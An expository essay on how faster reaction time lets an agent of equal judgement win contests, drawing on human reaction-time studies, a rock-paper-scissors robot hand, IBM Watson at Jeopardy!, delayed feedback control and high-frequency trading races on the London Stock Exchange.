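# Reaction speed as a competitive advantage: how an agent no smarter than humans can beat them

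## Reaction speed, knowledge and general intelligence

Reaction time, or latency, is the delay between an event and an agent's first action in response to it. The agent can be a person, an animal, a robot or a computer program. In most contests reaction time is one factor among many, but in some it decides the result. Two agents may judge equally well, meaning both would pick the same action in the same situation, yet one still wins nearly every time because it acts sooner. By the time the other acts, the situation has already changed.

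A robot hand at the University of Tokyo is a very clear example of winning by reaction speed alone. *High-speed Human / Robot Hand Interaction System* (Katsuki, Yamakawa and Ishikawa, 2015) describes the hand as always winning at rock-paper-scissors against people. The paper gives no tally of rounds, but its timings explain how the hand could always win. A high-speed camera system classifies the shape of the human hand every 2 milliseconds (ms). A person takes about 60 ms to form rock, paper or scissors. The robot hand starts to move about 30 ms after the human hand does and finishes within another 30 ms, so the two hands come to rest almost together and the person sees no lag.

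No amount of knowledge or reasoning can win rock-paper-scissors more often than it loses against an opponent who chooses at random. The robot needs to know only which shape beats which. It wins because it sees the other player's move before committing to its own. This is fairly called cheating, and a fast enough camera would reveal it, but the human player sees only an opponent that never loses.

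### Three kinds of speed

"Fast" can describe an agent's reaction time, action rate or thinking speed. Action rate is the number of separate actions an agent can carry out per unit of time, which video-game players measure in actions per minute (APM). Thinking speed is how much reasoning an agent completes per unit of clock time. An agent can be fast in any one of these ways without being fast in the other two.

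A car's airbag reacts quickly but has no knowledge or general intelligence. It fires once, within a few hundredths of a second of a crash.

A fast typist has a high action rate. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) takes 120 words a minute as the speed of an advanced typist. At five characters a word, that is 10 keystrokes a second, or one every 100 ms. A person needs about twice that long to respond to any signal, so the typist cannot be reacting to the letters one at a time. The typist reads ahead while the fingers work through a sequence that is already under way. The same typist slows down sharply when the text is a random string of characters, because familiarity with English helps the typist less. Action rate also does not measure precision, which is how closely an executed action matches the intended one, and ten keystrokes a second are of little use if half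 of them land on the wrong key.

The clearest example for thinking speed is a language model, a program that reads and produces text. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) graded OpenAI's GPT-5 on ten kinds of speed. It earned marks for reading, writing and simple arithmetic, but none for the other seven, which included reacting to a single signal and reacting to one of several signals. In its "thinking" mode, it often took a long time to answer. Such a model can process a lot of text in a minute and still make its first move late, because it has to finish reasoning first.

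How fast people think is harder to pin down. Zheng and Meister express it in bits per second, where one bit is the answer to one well-chosen yes-or-no question. English text is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so for the typist the sum is:

2 words per second × 5 characters per word × 1 bit per character = 10 bits per second

Estimates of how fast people process information are similar across very different activities: about 5 bits per second in laboratory choice experiments, 7 for strong Tetris players, 10 for a professional at the strategy game StarCraft, and 18 for the record holder at memorising a shuffled deck of cards. The estimate for reading is higher, at 28 to 45. By the same estimates, the senses take in around a billion bits per second.

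According to *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model* (2026), the researchers Sauerbrei and Pruszynski accept something like this limit for deliberate thought but not for the unconscious control of movement, which they say carries most of a person's information. The figure also measures output, such as choices made and keys pressed, and so reflects the reasoning behind it only indirectly. It still supports the modest conclusion that people choose their actions slowly, at a rate that varies by less than a factor of ten across tasks as different as Tetris and reading.

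### Where a human reaction spends its time

The simplest test of reaction time has one signal and one response. In *Factors influencing the latency of simple reaction time*, Woods, Wyma and colleagues (2015) asked 1,469 adults in New Zealand to click a mouse whenever a bull's-eye appeared on a monitor. The mean was 231 ms, or 213 ms after subtracting the delay of about 18 ms from the monitor and mouse. Other large studies had reported means between 233 and 397 ms. Woods and colleagues attributed this spread partly to slow equipment, since hardware and software can add as much as 100 ms. For a healthy adult and a clear visual signal, 200 to 250 ms is a fair working range.

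The first part of a person's reaction time is spent in the eye. A visual signal needs at least 40 ms to reach the visual cortex, the area at the back of the brain that first handles sight. *The role of differential delays in integrating transient visual and proprioceptive information* attributes most of this delay to the light-sensitive cells, which are slow to turn light into a nerve signal. By about 120 ms, most areas of the cortex are active. Electrodes on the scalp pick up the visual response at about the same time. In *Stimulus-dependent deliberation process leading to a specific motor action*, people looked at arrows, and the response peaked roughly 110 ms after an arrow appeared. They pressed a key at about 265 ms.

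The path from brain to muscle is quicker. A signal takes at most about 25 ms to travel from the motor cortex, which issues commands for movement, to a thumb muscle, according to *Convergent Associative Motor Cortical Plasticity*. The muscle then has to contract and move the finger. In *The Speed of Neural Visual Motion Perception and Processing*, Hülsdünker, Ostermann and Mierau (2019) recorded muscle activity in 37 elite table tennis players with a mean age of 13 and a half. The muscle became active 181 ms after a pattern on the screen began to move fast, and the button went down at 232 ms, so contracting the muscle and moving the finger took about 50 ms.

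Subtracting 40 ms for the eye, 25 for the nerve and 50 for the muscle from the total of 232 ms leaves a little under 120 ms for the brain. This estimate is rough, because the figures come from different people looking at different things. Woods and colleagues found a compatible split by measuring how long each person needed just to tap a finger and subtracting that from their reaction time. They got 131 ms for detecting the signal and about 100 ms for producing the movement. Reaction time in their sample rose by about half a millisecond per year of age, entirely because movement took longer, while detection was as fast at sixty as at twenty.

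None of these delays comes from poor judgement, and a cleverer person would still have to wait for the light-sensitive cells to respond. Expecting the signal does help. People in the New Zealand experiment responded about 28 ms sooner when the pause before the signal had been long, because by then they were ready for it. Some clicked before they could have seen anything, and Woods and colleagues threw out every response faster than 110 ms as a false alarm. In a contest, though, a slow-reacting player who knows enough to guess correctly what comes next can keep up with a quick one.

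Most real situations also require a choice. In a choice reaction, several signals are possible and each calls for its own response. Der and Deary (2017), in *The relationship between intelligence and reaction time varies with age*, tested simple and choice reactions on the same device. In the simple test, people rested a finger on a button and pressed it when a zero appeared. In the choice test, they rested four fingers on four buttons and pressed the one that matched the digit shown, from 1 to 4. Thirty-year-olds averaged 290 ms on the simple test and 539 ms on the choice test. At age 69, the averages were 354 ms and 729 ms.

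Psychologists have long described the cost of choosing with a formula:

reaction time = a + b × log₂(n)

Here n is the number of equally likely signals, a is a fixed time, and b is the time added by each bit of uncertainty, which varies with the task. In the experiments of *Human information processing in complex networks* (2019), people responded to long sequences of signals, and each extra bit of surprise added 32 ms to their reaction time. At that rate, four equally likely digits, or two bits, would add 64 ms, far less than the 249 ms gap that Der and Deary measured in their youngest group. People presumably spend much of the remaining time reading the digit and finding the finger that belongs to it. They take 200 to 250 ms to react in the easiest possible case, and may need half a second when they have to choose between several actions.

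### Knowledge and general intelligence

Knowledge here means the facts, patterns and practised responses an agent already has when a contest starts. General intelligence is the ability to work out good actions in unfamiliar situations across many kinds of task. A chess player who has memorised an opening uses knowledge for the first dozen moves and needs intelligence once the opponent departs from the memorised moves.

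Psychologists draw a similar line. The most widely used classification of human mental abilities is the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory. The three psychologists it is named after and their successors developed it using factor analysis, a statistical method that looks for groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well. The theory has one general ability at the top, a set of broad abilities in the middle and more than 80 narrow ones below, though Horn never accepted the single general ability. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) reproduces a list of 16 broad abilities by the psychologist Kevin McGrew. On that list, fluid reasoning, which is reasoning about new problems, is the closest match to general intelligence as defined above. The list treats acquired knowledge, cognitive processing speed, reaction speed and speed of movement as separate abilities.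 Testers measure cognitive processing speed over two or three minutes of easy items, and reaction speed one response at a time.

That separation is useful for machines too. Hendrycks and colleagues define artificial general intelligence, or AGI, as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They score it on ten abilities adapted from the theory, each worth ten points out of a hundred. Between GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5, the total rose from 27 to 57 and the score for reasoning on unfamiliar problems rose from 0 to 7, while the score for speed stayed at 3. Part of the reason is that several of the speed tests use images or sound, which GPT-5 handled slowly, but the comparison still shows that reasoning improved a great deal and reaction speed did not. *A minimal dynamical model* instead counts a machine's processing and reaction speed as part of its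 fluid ability. That simplification would obscure the difference between an agent that reasons better than others and one that only reacts faster.

In people, reaction speed and intelligence go together to some extent. Der and Deary gave 2,196 people in the west of Scotland a test of general intelligence along with their two reaction tests. The correlation between simple reaction time and the test score was −0.27 at age 30, −0.30 at 50 and −0.32 at 69. (The sign is negative because a shorter time goes with a higher score.) For the four-way choice it was −0.44, −0.47 and −0.53. Der and Deary call the relationship strong, and for psychology it is. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one measure that the other accounts for, which is between 7 and 10 percent for simple reactions and between 19 and 28 percent for choices. The intelligence test may favour quick people, since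 it has 65 questions to answer in ten minutes. For simple reactions, the link was also found mainly among people with low scores. Schooling seems to matter even less, as Woods and colleagues found no significant relation between education and reaction time.

The correlation also doesn't show what causes what. Schubert and Frischkorn (2020), in *Neurocognitive Psychometrics of Intelligence*, note that reaction time depends on several mental processes, any of which might explain its link with intelligence. To test the direction of cause, Schubert, Hagemann and colleagues (2018), in *Faster, but not smarter*, gave people nicotine through the skin, in a double-blind design, to speed up their information processing, and measured whether their intelligence scores changed. A conference abstract on the work, *Faster equals smarter*, reports no significant effect (p = 0.078) and suggests that some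 structural property of the brain makes a person both quicker and more intelligent. With about 45 participants and a result that close to the usual threshold of 0.05, the experiment could easily have missed a small effect. If the suggestion is right, though, the correlation comes from how brains are built, and machines need not show it. For example, an engineer can give a machine a faster camera without changing the program that decides what to do.

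### Skill and the Elo rating

Skill here means how well an agent does in a given contest under its rules, whether its success comes from quick reactions, long study or deep thought. By that definition, the Tokyo robot is extremely skilled at rock-paper-scissors.

The usual scale for skill is the Elo rating, which began in chess. A win counts as 1, a draw as a half and a loss as 0, and the difference between two ratings predicts the average score. If player A has rating R_A and player B has rating R_B, the expected score of A is:

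E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

Equal ratings give an expected score of 0.5. A lead of 200 points gives 1 / (1 + 10^(−0.5)), or 0.76, so a player who wins 76 percent of games, with no draws, is about 200 points stronger than the opponent. A lead of 400 points gives 0.91. The expected score depends only on the difference between the ratings, and the scale has no upper limit. A player who wins every game, like the robot, would need an infinite lead to have an expected score of 1.

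The rating doesn't show where the wins come from, but a change in the rules can. Suppose someone adds a lag of 200 ms to the robot's movements, so that it reacts after about 230 ms, much as a person would. To finish on time, it now has to start moving its hand before there is anything to see. Its expected score against a random player falls to one half, and it loses its entire lead, even though its knowledge hasn't changed. A lag that makes a machine react no faster than a person is called an imposed delay, and the rating points a machine loses under one directly measure how much its reaction speed contributed to its rating.

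### Speed and superintelligence

Discussions of AI that outperforms people often start from superintelligence, a mind that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every domain. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's chapter summary, describes the three forms that the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. A speed superintelligence can do whatever a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together and does best on tasks that split into parts. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people in practice cannot, but it need not be faster than they are.

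An agent that beats people by reacting sooner need not be a speed, collective or quality superintelligence. The robot hand is a single simple system, so it is not a collective, and it plays a game that small children play, so it has no superior quality of mind. Its advantage is most easily confused with speed superintelligence because both involve speed, but Bostrom uses that term for a system that has the full range of human abilities and thinks faster, and the robot has only one ability. A powerful intellect can also react slowly. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of a large retailer, which can solve far more problems than any one of its employees. When someone steals chewing gum from a shop, the company responds only as fast as the employee at the door, and it must have done any thinking it contributes months or years before.

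## Why the faster of two equal agents wins

The argument that faster reactions win contests has three premises:

1. Two agents judge equally well when they have the same information.
2. One of them reacts sooner, and carries out its actions just as quickly and precisely as the other.
3. The contest rewards an earlier action, or an action that takes account of more recent events.

If all three premises are true, the faster agent gets better results on average. The argument doesn't depend on how clever the agents are, since the first premise requires only that they be equally clever. But any of the premises can be false.

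### Testing the premises

Two people rarely have equal judgement, because they differ in what they know and how well they reason, but it is easy to give two machines equal judgement by running the same program on both and delaying one. The agents are no longer equal if one gains its speed by thinking less. A chess player who replies at once usually plays worse than the same player would after a minute's thought. The argument therefore applies only to speed that doesn't change the quality of an agent's decisions, such as speed from a better camera or a stronger motor.

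The second premise is needed because an agent that starts sooner can still finish later. The physicist Niels Bohr wondered why the gunman who draws first in a Western loses the duel. He suggested that people draw faster in response to an opponent than when they decide to draw themselves. *The quick and the dead* (Welchman, Stanley and colleagues, 2010) tested this with pairs of people who faced each other and raced to press their own row of three buttons in a fixed order. There was no start signal. They had to wait out a hidden delay that varied around 2.5 seconds, so each person started some of the races and reacted to the opponent's start in others.

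Bohr was right that people move faster when they react. The same person completed the sequence 21 ms, or about 9 percent, faster when reacting than when moving first. But reactors started 207 ms after their opponents on average, so moving faster recovered only about a tenth of the lost time, and they rarely won. They also missed buttons more often.

The third premise is false for many contests. In *Reactive Reinforcement Learning in Asynchronous Environments*, Travnik, Mathewson and colleagues (2018) distinguish synchronous environments, which stay as they are until the agent acts, from asynchronous ones, which keep changing while the agent computes. Chess without a clock is synchronous, so a quick reply earns nothing, but road traffic is asynchronous.

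In the American quiz show *Jeopardy!*, speed matters on most clues because the first player to press a button after the host finishes reading gets to answer. In the final round, all the players have 30 seconds to write down an answer, so finishing in two seconds gives no advantage (Tesauro, Gondek and colleagues, 2014, *Analysis of Watson's Strategies for Playing Jeopardy!*).

### Taking a contested opportunity first

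A contested opportunity is a gain that goes to whichever agent acts on it first. An agent that arrives a millisecond late gets as little as one that arrives a minute late. Trading firms race each other for gains of this kind.

How often a small lead wins depends on how much reaction times vary. Suppose agent A takes 220 ms on average and agent B takes 250 ms, and each has a standard deviation of 30 ms, which is a measure of how far single reactions stray from the average. If both follow the bell-shaped normal distribution and vary independently, the gap between them is also normally distributed. Its mean is 30 ms and its standard deviation is √(30² + 30²), or 42.4 ms. The chance that A is first is then:

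P(A first) = Φ(30 / 42.4) = Φ(0.71) ≈ 0.76

Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below the point z standard deviations above its mean. A 30 ms advantage is therefore equivalent to a lead of about 200 Elo points in a contest decided only by who acts first.

Consistency matters as much as the average. With the same 30 ms lead, the faster agent would win 92 percent of the time if both agents had a standard deviation of 15 ms, but only 64 percent if it were 60 ms. Real reaction times aren't quite normally distributed, because a person is occasionally very late but can never be equally early. Welchman and colleagues found this lopsided pattern in their duels. The 76 percent figure is therefore an approximation, though a reasonable one for two agents of the same kind.

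Variation in a person's reaction time hardly matters against a machine. A machine that always reacts in 20 ms beats a person who averages 230 ms by an average of 210 ms, which is seven times the person's standard deviation. The person can realistically win only by guessing when the signal will come and starting before it.

IBM's question-answering computer Watson illustrates the size of this advantage in *Jeopardy!*, a game that also requires knowledge. Tesauro and colleagues estimated that when both human opponents also tried to press the button, Watson got in first about 80 percent of the time against average contestants, 73 percent against champions and 70 percent against the very best. Three equally quick players would each get in first 33 percent of the time. The humans who beat Watson to the button presumably did so by timing their press to the moment the host finished reading.

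Buzzing first is worth most when the opponents also know the answer. Average Jeopardy! contestants tried to answer 61 percent of clues and got 87 percent of those right. Tesauro and colleagues estimated that the ten best players on record tried 85.5 percent and got 91.5 percent of those right. Against such players, an agent that relied only on knowing more would find few clues that it alone could answer, and most of the points would go to whoever buzzed first. In a televised match in February 2011, Watson scored 77,147 against 24,000 for Ken Jennings and 21,600 for Brad Rutter.

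That result reflects more than reaction speed. Watson had strengths and gaps in its knowledge, so Watson and its opponents were not equal in judgement. It also placed bets and chose clues unusually well. Tesauro and colleagues found that, in simulated games, better strategy raised Watson's share of wins from 50 to 70 percent with no change in its speed at the button.

### Acting on later information

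The faster agent sometimes wins by acting second. The rock-paper-scissors robot in Tokyo beats its human opponent because it is fast enough to wait for the human's move and still respond in time.

A response to events relies on information at least as old as the agent's reaction time. If an action has to begin at a fixed moment, an agent that reacts in 230 ms must base it on what was visible 230 ms earlier, while an agent that reacts in 20 ms can watch for another 210 ms and still begin on time. A pedestrian walking at 1.5 metres per second covers 35 cm in 230 ms but only 3 cm in 20 ms. Two drivers with identical judgement but these different reaction times would therefore steer around slightly different positions, and the one who reacts faster would be closer to where the pedestrian actually is.

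In rock-paper-scissors, those extra milliseconds let the robot see which shape the person is making. Katsuki and colleagues describe a very simple method. The software turns each camera image into black and white and finds the tip of a finger. It then scans along a line a few pixels behind the tip and counts how often the image switches between black and white. The count shows how many fingers the person has extended, and so whether the hand is forming rock, paper or scissors. The controller then moves the robot's fingers into the winning shape. Their joints can turn 180 degrees in a tenth of a second, according to the University of Tokyo's *Development of High-speed Robot* (2018). The image processing ran on a Dell desktop computer with Windows XP and 2 gigabytes of memory.

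This procedure involves no strategy, since the robot keeps no record of earlier rounds and has no model of its opponent. Programs that play rock-paper-scissors against each other do need such a model to win a tournament, because neither program can see the other's move before choosing. Tesauro and colleagues note that the best programs study how their opponents have played and adapt.

The robot would lose its advantage and have to guess if its opponent kept their hand behind a screen until the shape was complete. Faster reactions help only if something revealing happens after the slower agent's last chance to use new information and before the faster agent's.

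### Correcting errors sooner

Many tasks consist of a long series of corrections, such as keeping a vehicle on course or a stick upright. If nobody corrects an error, it grows, and the larger it is the faster it grows. A simple way to hold it is proportional correction, in which the agent pushes back with a force in proportion to the error it observes. With a reaction time of d, that observation is always d seconds old:

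rate of change of the error at time t = a × error(t) − k × error(t − d)

Here a is the rate at which an uncorrected error grows and k is the strength of the correction. If there were no delay, any k greater than a would bring the error back to zero. Kunisch and Rodrigues (2025), in *Stabilization of Nonautonomous Linear Parabolic Equations with Inputs Subject to Time-Delay*, prove that with a delay no value of k works once a × d reaches 1. They also give the longest delay that a particular k can tolerate:

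longest delay = arccos(a / k) / √(k² − a²)

This is close to 1/a when k is barely larger than a, and it shrinks towards zero as k grows. A strong correction based on an old observation continues after the error has gone, so the system overshoots and needs correcting in the opposite direction.

If the growth rate a is 5 per second, an uncorrected error nearly triples every 200 ms, and the delay d must be below 200 ms for an agent to control it. An agent with a reaction time of 230 ms has an a × d of 1.15, so it fails however hard or gently it pushes. By the time its first correction takes effect, the error has grown to 3.2 times its original size. An agent with a reaction time of 20 ms has an a × d of 0.1 and begins correcting when the error is only 11 percent larger, so it succeeds with any k from just above 5 to about 75.

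People meet a similar limit when they balance a stick. A short stick topples faster than a long one, so it leaves less time to respond. Kovacs, Milton and Insperger (2019), in *Virtual stick balancing*, use a model of an agent that responds to both the angle of the stick and the speed at which it is tipping. Knowing the speed helps, and raises the limit on growth rate times delay from 1 to about 1.4. The shortest stick that such an agent can balance is:

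shortest length = ¾ × g × d²

where g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8 metres per second squared. A delay of 230 ms gives 39 cm and a delay of 20 ms gives 3 mm.

Kovacs and colleagues tested the formula on 27 beginners, who balanced a stick on a computer screen by moving a mouse. To measure reaction time during the task, the researchers made the stick vanish for half a second and recorded how soon people corrected it after it came back. Reaction time averaged 270 ms, and the screen and software added 122 ms of delay. The researchers then added delays of 50 to 300 ms, in steps of 50, and looked for the shortest stick each person could keep balanced for 20 seconds. By the formula, the largest added delay should roughly triple that length, from 1.1 to 3.5 metres.

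Everyone needed a longer stick than the formula's minimum, as expected, since people misjudge angles and push imprecisely. For 21 of the 27 participants, a curve that rises with the square of the delay explained more than 85 percent of the variation in stick length. Each person did the same task at different delays, so this is close to a direct test of the argument about equal agents. Because everyone faced the delays in increasing order, tiredness could have exaggerated the effect, but nobody complained of it, and practice would have reduced the effect.

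Prediction loosens the limit. Simple correction treats an old error as if it were the present one. An agent that knows how errors grow, and remembers its own recent pushes, can estimate the present error instead:

predicted error = e^(a × d) × (error seen d seconds ago) + effect of its own pushes since then

If the estimate is accurate, the agent can correct the error almost as if it had no delay. Kunisch and Rodrigues use this kind of predictor to stabilise systems whose inputs arrive late. *Pole balancing on the fingertip* models people in the same way, with a control force that depends on the delayed position and speed of the stick and on the pushes made during the last reaction time. Game-playing programs can also learn to predict. Travnik and colleagues consider the extreme case of an imaginary agent with a perfect model of its surroundings. It gains nothing from observing or learning,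 so it should only act, much as an expert musician can play a familiar piece without listening for each note.

An agent can use its knowledge to predict what will happen, but this only partly makes up for a slow reaction. No model predicts a gust of wind that hasn't started yet, and small measurement errors grow during the delay. *Understanding Robust Control Theory Via Stick Balancing* (Leong and Doyle, 2016) proves that every linear controller, including one that predicts, amplifies measurement errors by a factor of at least e^(a × d) in the worst case. At a growth rate a of 5 per second, this minimum is 3.2 for a delay d of 230 ms and 1.1 for a delay of 20 ms. With the longer delay, if a person's view of the stick is off by 1 mm, back and forth at the worst possible frequency, the stick sways by at least 3.2 mm. The minimum is higher for someone who looks at the lower part of the stick,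 so knowing where to look also helps.

Travnik and colleagues built two machine learners with equal judgement but different reaction times. Both used SARSA, a standard method for learning from rewards which action to take in each situation. The conventional version observes the new situation, chooses an action, updates what it has learned and then acts. Their reactive version acts as soon as it has chosen and updates afterwards. The two learn the same behaviour in the same way in a synchronous environment, but in an asynchronous one the conventional version reacts later by about the time its update takes.

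In the first experiment, a robot arm swung at constant speed and the program had to stop it as soon as an emergency signal appeared. The researchers lengthened each update by up to 500 ms. The reactive version typically took about half the added delay to react, because the signal arrived on average halfway through an update. The conventional version also had to complete the whole next update before it stopped the arm. With an added delay of 500 ms, this implies reaction times of roughly 250 ms for the reactive version and 750 ms for the conventional one.

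The second experiment put an egg under the arm. A person watched the arm come down and pressed a button to stop it as close to the egg as possible without touching it. The program only had to stop the arm when the person pressed the button. With an extra delay of 50 ms, the conventional version had more than four times as many failed stops as the reactive one, which did about as well as a hard-wired stop.

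Only four people took part, with 80 attempts for each version, and the researchers had designed the task to depend on reaction time. The size of the effect is therefore weak evidence about other tasks. Participants also couldn't learn to compensate by pressing 50 ms early, because the two versions alternated at random and nobody knew which one was running.

### Repeating a small advantage

A small advantage in one exchange becomes a large one over many. Suppose the faster agent wins 55 percent of exchanges and each exchange is independent of the others. Over 101 exchanges it expects to win 55.6, with a standard deviation of:

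√(101 × 0.55 × 0.45) ≈ 5.0

If the faster agent has a 55 percent chance of winning each independent exchange, its chance of winning a majority is about 63 percent over 11 exchanges, 84 percent over 101, and 99.9 percent over 1,001.

If both agents' reaction times have the same spread of 30 ms, an agent needs to be only about 5 ms faster on average to win 55 percent of races. A lead of 1 ms wins only 51 percent, too small an edge for a spectator to notice, but over 10,001 races the faster agent wins the majority 98 percent of the time. The faster agent therefore wins a contest of many short exchanges far more reliably than a single duel.

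The calculation assumes that the exchanges don't affect each other, but in real contests they usually do, and winning one often makes the next easier. In *Jeopardy!*, the player who answers correctly chooses the next clue. Some clues are hidden Daily Doubles, which only the player who chose them may answer, and that player can bet a large part of their score. Pressing the buzzer first can therefore lead to a chance to score that no opponent can contest. In 55 practice games against former champions, Watson chose half of all the clues and found 53 percent of the Daily Doubles, where an equal share would have been a third. It won 39 of the games, and in 30 of those it was too far ahead before the final round for anyone to catch it.

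Dependence between rounds can also help the slower agent. After losing repeatedly, it may notice the pattern and start to anticipate its opponent's moves, or steer the contest towards areas where speed doesn't matter.

### When acting first does not pay

Acting first is worthwhile only if the action is right often enough. Suppose a correct action gains 1 point, a wrong one costs L points and doing nothing scores zero. An agent that is right with probability p can expect:

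p × 1 − (1 − p) × L

This is above zero only when p is greater than L / (1 + L). If a mistake loses as many points as a success gains, L is 1 and the agent must be right more than 50 percent of the time. If a mistake loses nine times as many, L is 9 and the agent must be right more than 90 percent of the time. An agent that is right 80 percent of the time gains 0.6 points per action on average in the first case. In the second, it loses 1 point per action on average, so acting faster and more often increases its losses.

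*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) applies the same rule to exams and to tests of AI models. It proposes telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold t, and subtracting t / (1 − t) points for each mistake. With a threshold of 90 percent, the penalty is 9 points. Most current tests subtract nothing, so L is zero and guessing always scores better on average than not answering.

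In a race, doing nothing can leave an agent worse off, because a rival can take the prize. A wrong answer in *Jeopardy!* loses as much as a right one gains, which suggests buzzing in only when at least 50 percent confident, and Watson used that threshold by default. Several former contestants told Tesauro and colleagues that this was recklessly low, but the researchers calculated that early in a game it is slightly too high, even for a human player. Staying silent gives an opponent the chance to score, so the threshold should be 42 to 44 percent, depending on the value of the clue.

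The confidence threshold for answering rises sharply once another player has answered wrongly. Players tend to find the same clues hard, so an opponent's mistake suggests that their own answer may be wrong too. For a human player, the threshold rises to between 67 and 69 percent after one wrong answer, and to around 80 percent after two.

Waiting can also improve the decision, so whether an agent should use its lead in reaction time depends on how much it loses by being wrong. Suppose a right action gains 1 point and a wrong one loses L points. The agent would be right 80 percent of the time if it acted now and 95 percent of the time if it looked a little longer, but a rival would take the opportunity during that wait 40 percent of the time. If L is 1, acting now earns 0.6 points on average, while waiting earns 0.54 (0.9 when the opportunity remains), so it is better to act now. If L is 9,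 acting now loses 1 point on average, while waiting earns 0.3 (0.5 when the opportunity remains), so it is better to wait.

Sometimes an agent shouldn't act, however sure it is. In one of Watson's practice games, Watson wrongly answered the last clue before the final round and dropped to 23,200 points. The second-placed player, a former champion, had 12,800, more than half of Watson's score and enough to stay in contention. The champion then pressed the button, also answered wrongly, and lost 2,000 points, which left less than half of Watson's total and no way to win. According to Tesauro and colleagues, a correct answer would not have improved the champion's chances either.

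## High-frequency trading

Stock exchanges reward fast reactions because when two traders want the same shares at the same price, the one whose message arrives first gets them. High-frequency trading is automated trading in which firms compete to respond to new information within microseconds (millionths of a second). A person who needs 231 ms to click a mouse takes 231,000 microseconds.

### How a price goes out of date

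For each stock, an exchange keeps an order book, a list of the offers to buy and sell that nobody has accepted yet. Suppose the best offer to buy a share is £9.99 and the best offer to sell is £10.01. Anyone who wants to trade immediately has to accept one of these prices. A market maker is a trader who posts both offers and earns the 2p difference, called the spread, whenever one person sells to it and another buys from it. Other traders pay the spread in return for being able to trade immediately.

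Each offer stays in the book until somebody accepts it or the market maker cancels it. If news raises the value of the share to £10.10, the offer to sell at £10.01 becomes a stale quote, a price that no longer reflects what everyone knows. Whoever accepts it gains 9p a share at the market maker's expense.

Racing to trade against stale quotes is known as latency arbitrage. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, give the example of a future on the S&P 500, a contract whose value follows the shares of 500 large American companies. A race might go as follows:

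1. The price of the future jumps in Chicago.
2. Microwave links and fibre-optic cables carry the new price to computers that trading firms keep beside other exchanges.
3. Each firm's computer compares it with the offers on related assets, such as a fund that holds the same 500 shares, and finds a stale one.
4. The market maker's computer sends a message to cancel the offer, while the other firms' computers send messages to accept it.
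5. The exchange processes the messages one at a time. The first takes effect, and the senders of the others learn that they were too late.
6. If another firm was first, it now holds an asset that it bought below the new price.

A firm can win this race without knowing anything the others don't. They all see the same price change and know what it means, so their judgement is equal for practical purposes.

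### Why the market maker usually loses

Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, model a race among N equally fast firms. One is the market maker, and the other N − 1 try to trade against its quote when it goes stale, which traders call sniping. All N firms send their messages at the same moment, and because the exchange can process only one at a time, each has a 1/N chance of being first. The market maker escapes only if its own message is first, so the probability that someone hits its quote is:

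P(hit) = (N − 1) / N

With six firms, the market maker loses five races in six, or 83 percent, even though none of its rivals is faster. Better equipment doesn't help it for long, since the rivals can buy the same equipment. A market maker slower than all the others would lose every race.

Market makers recover these losses by charging a wider spread. Suppose news moves the value of a share by 10p once a minute, and ordinary investors trade one share nine times a minute for reasons unrelated to the news. Let h be half the spread, which is what an investor pays on each trade. Each race is then worth 10 − h pence to a sniper who wins it. Firms can choose either role, so the spread settles where both roles pay the same:

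9h − (5/6)(10 − h) = (1/6)(10 − h)

The left side is the market maker's income from investors minus its losses to snipers, and the right side is the expected gain of one sniper. The solution is h = 1, which gives the spread of 2p in the example above. Each of the six firms makes 1.5p a minute, for a total of 9p, which is what the investors pay.

The number of firms cancels out of the equation, so twelve firms would charge the same spread and make 0.75p each. The firms' speed doesn't appear in it, so if every firm became ten times faster, the races would be shorter but worth just as much. But a firm that didn't keep up would win none of them, so each has a reason to keep spending on speed. In 2010, Spread Networks finished a nearly straight cable between New York and Chicago, at an estimated cost of $300 million. The cable cut the round trip for a message from 16 ms to 13 ms, and within a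 few years microwave links had cut it to 8.5 ms.

Prices from 2005 to 2011 fit this prediction. Budish, Cramton and Shim compared the prices of the S&P 500 future and the largest fund that tracks the same index. The typical price gap lasted 97 ms in 2005 and 7 ms in 2011, but the profit available from each gap hardly changed. They estimated that trading on the gaps between these two assets was worth about $75 million a year.

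### Races on the London Stock Exchange

Researchers had trouble measuring races across a whole market because the usual records show only changes to the order book. A firm that tries to accept an offer too late changes nothing and so does not appear in them, which makes a race with one winner and four losers look like an ordinary trade. But the exchange sends the losers an error message. Aquilina and colleagues obtained all the messages between firms and the exchange, including the errors, through a legal request by the UK's financial regulator.

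The data cover the 350 largest companies on the London Stock Exchange from 17 August to 16 October 2015. Dropping one day with corrupted records left 43 trading days and about 2.2 billion messages. A single clock timestamped each message as it reached the outer edge of the exchange's network, where the race ends from the firms' point of view.

The researchers counted a race when at least two participants tried to accept or cancel offers in the same stock at the same price, and at least one succeeded and at least one failed. The messages also had to arrive too close together for the second sender to have been responding to the first. The exchange typically took about 150 microseconds to process a message and report the result, and the fastest firms needed another 29 microseconds to respond. A second message that arrived less than about 179 microseconds after the first therefore had to be a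 response to the same earlier event. The researchers capped the gap at 500 microseconds.

By this definition, the 100 largest stocks averaged 537 races a day each, or about one a minute. If messages had arrived at random, two would have come within 500 microseconds of each other only three or four times a day, so coincidence explains almost none of the races. The next 250 stocks averaged 70 races a day each.

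The winner's most common lead over the first loser was 5 to 10 microseconds, while the median was 46 and the mean was 79. Light in a glass fibre travels about a kilometre in 5 microseconds, so the most common lead is equivalent to one or two kilometres of cable. In about 4 percent of races, the loser's message reached the exchange before the winner's, but small random delays inside the exchange's computers reversed the order.

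The races in an average large stock lasted a total of 0.043 seconds a day. About 22 percent of the day's trading by value took place in that time.

Six firms won 82 percent of the races in the 100 largest stocks, and one of the same six was the first loser in about 85 percent. The most successful firm won 21 percent of races and was the first loser in 18 percent, while the runner-up won 18 percent and was the first loser in 27 percent. This matches the model's prediction that firms of nearly equal speed win some races and lose many others, while slower firms win hardly any.

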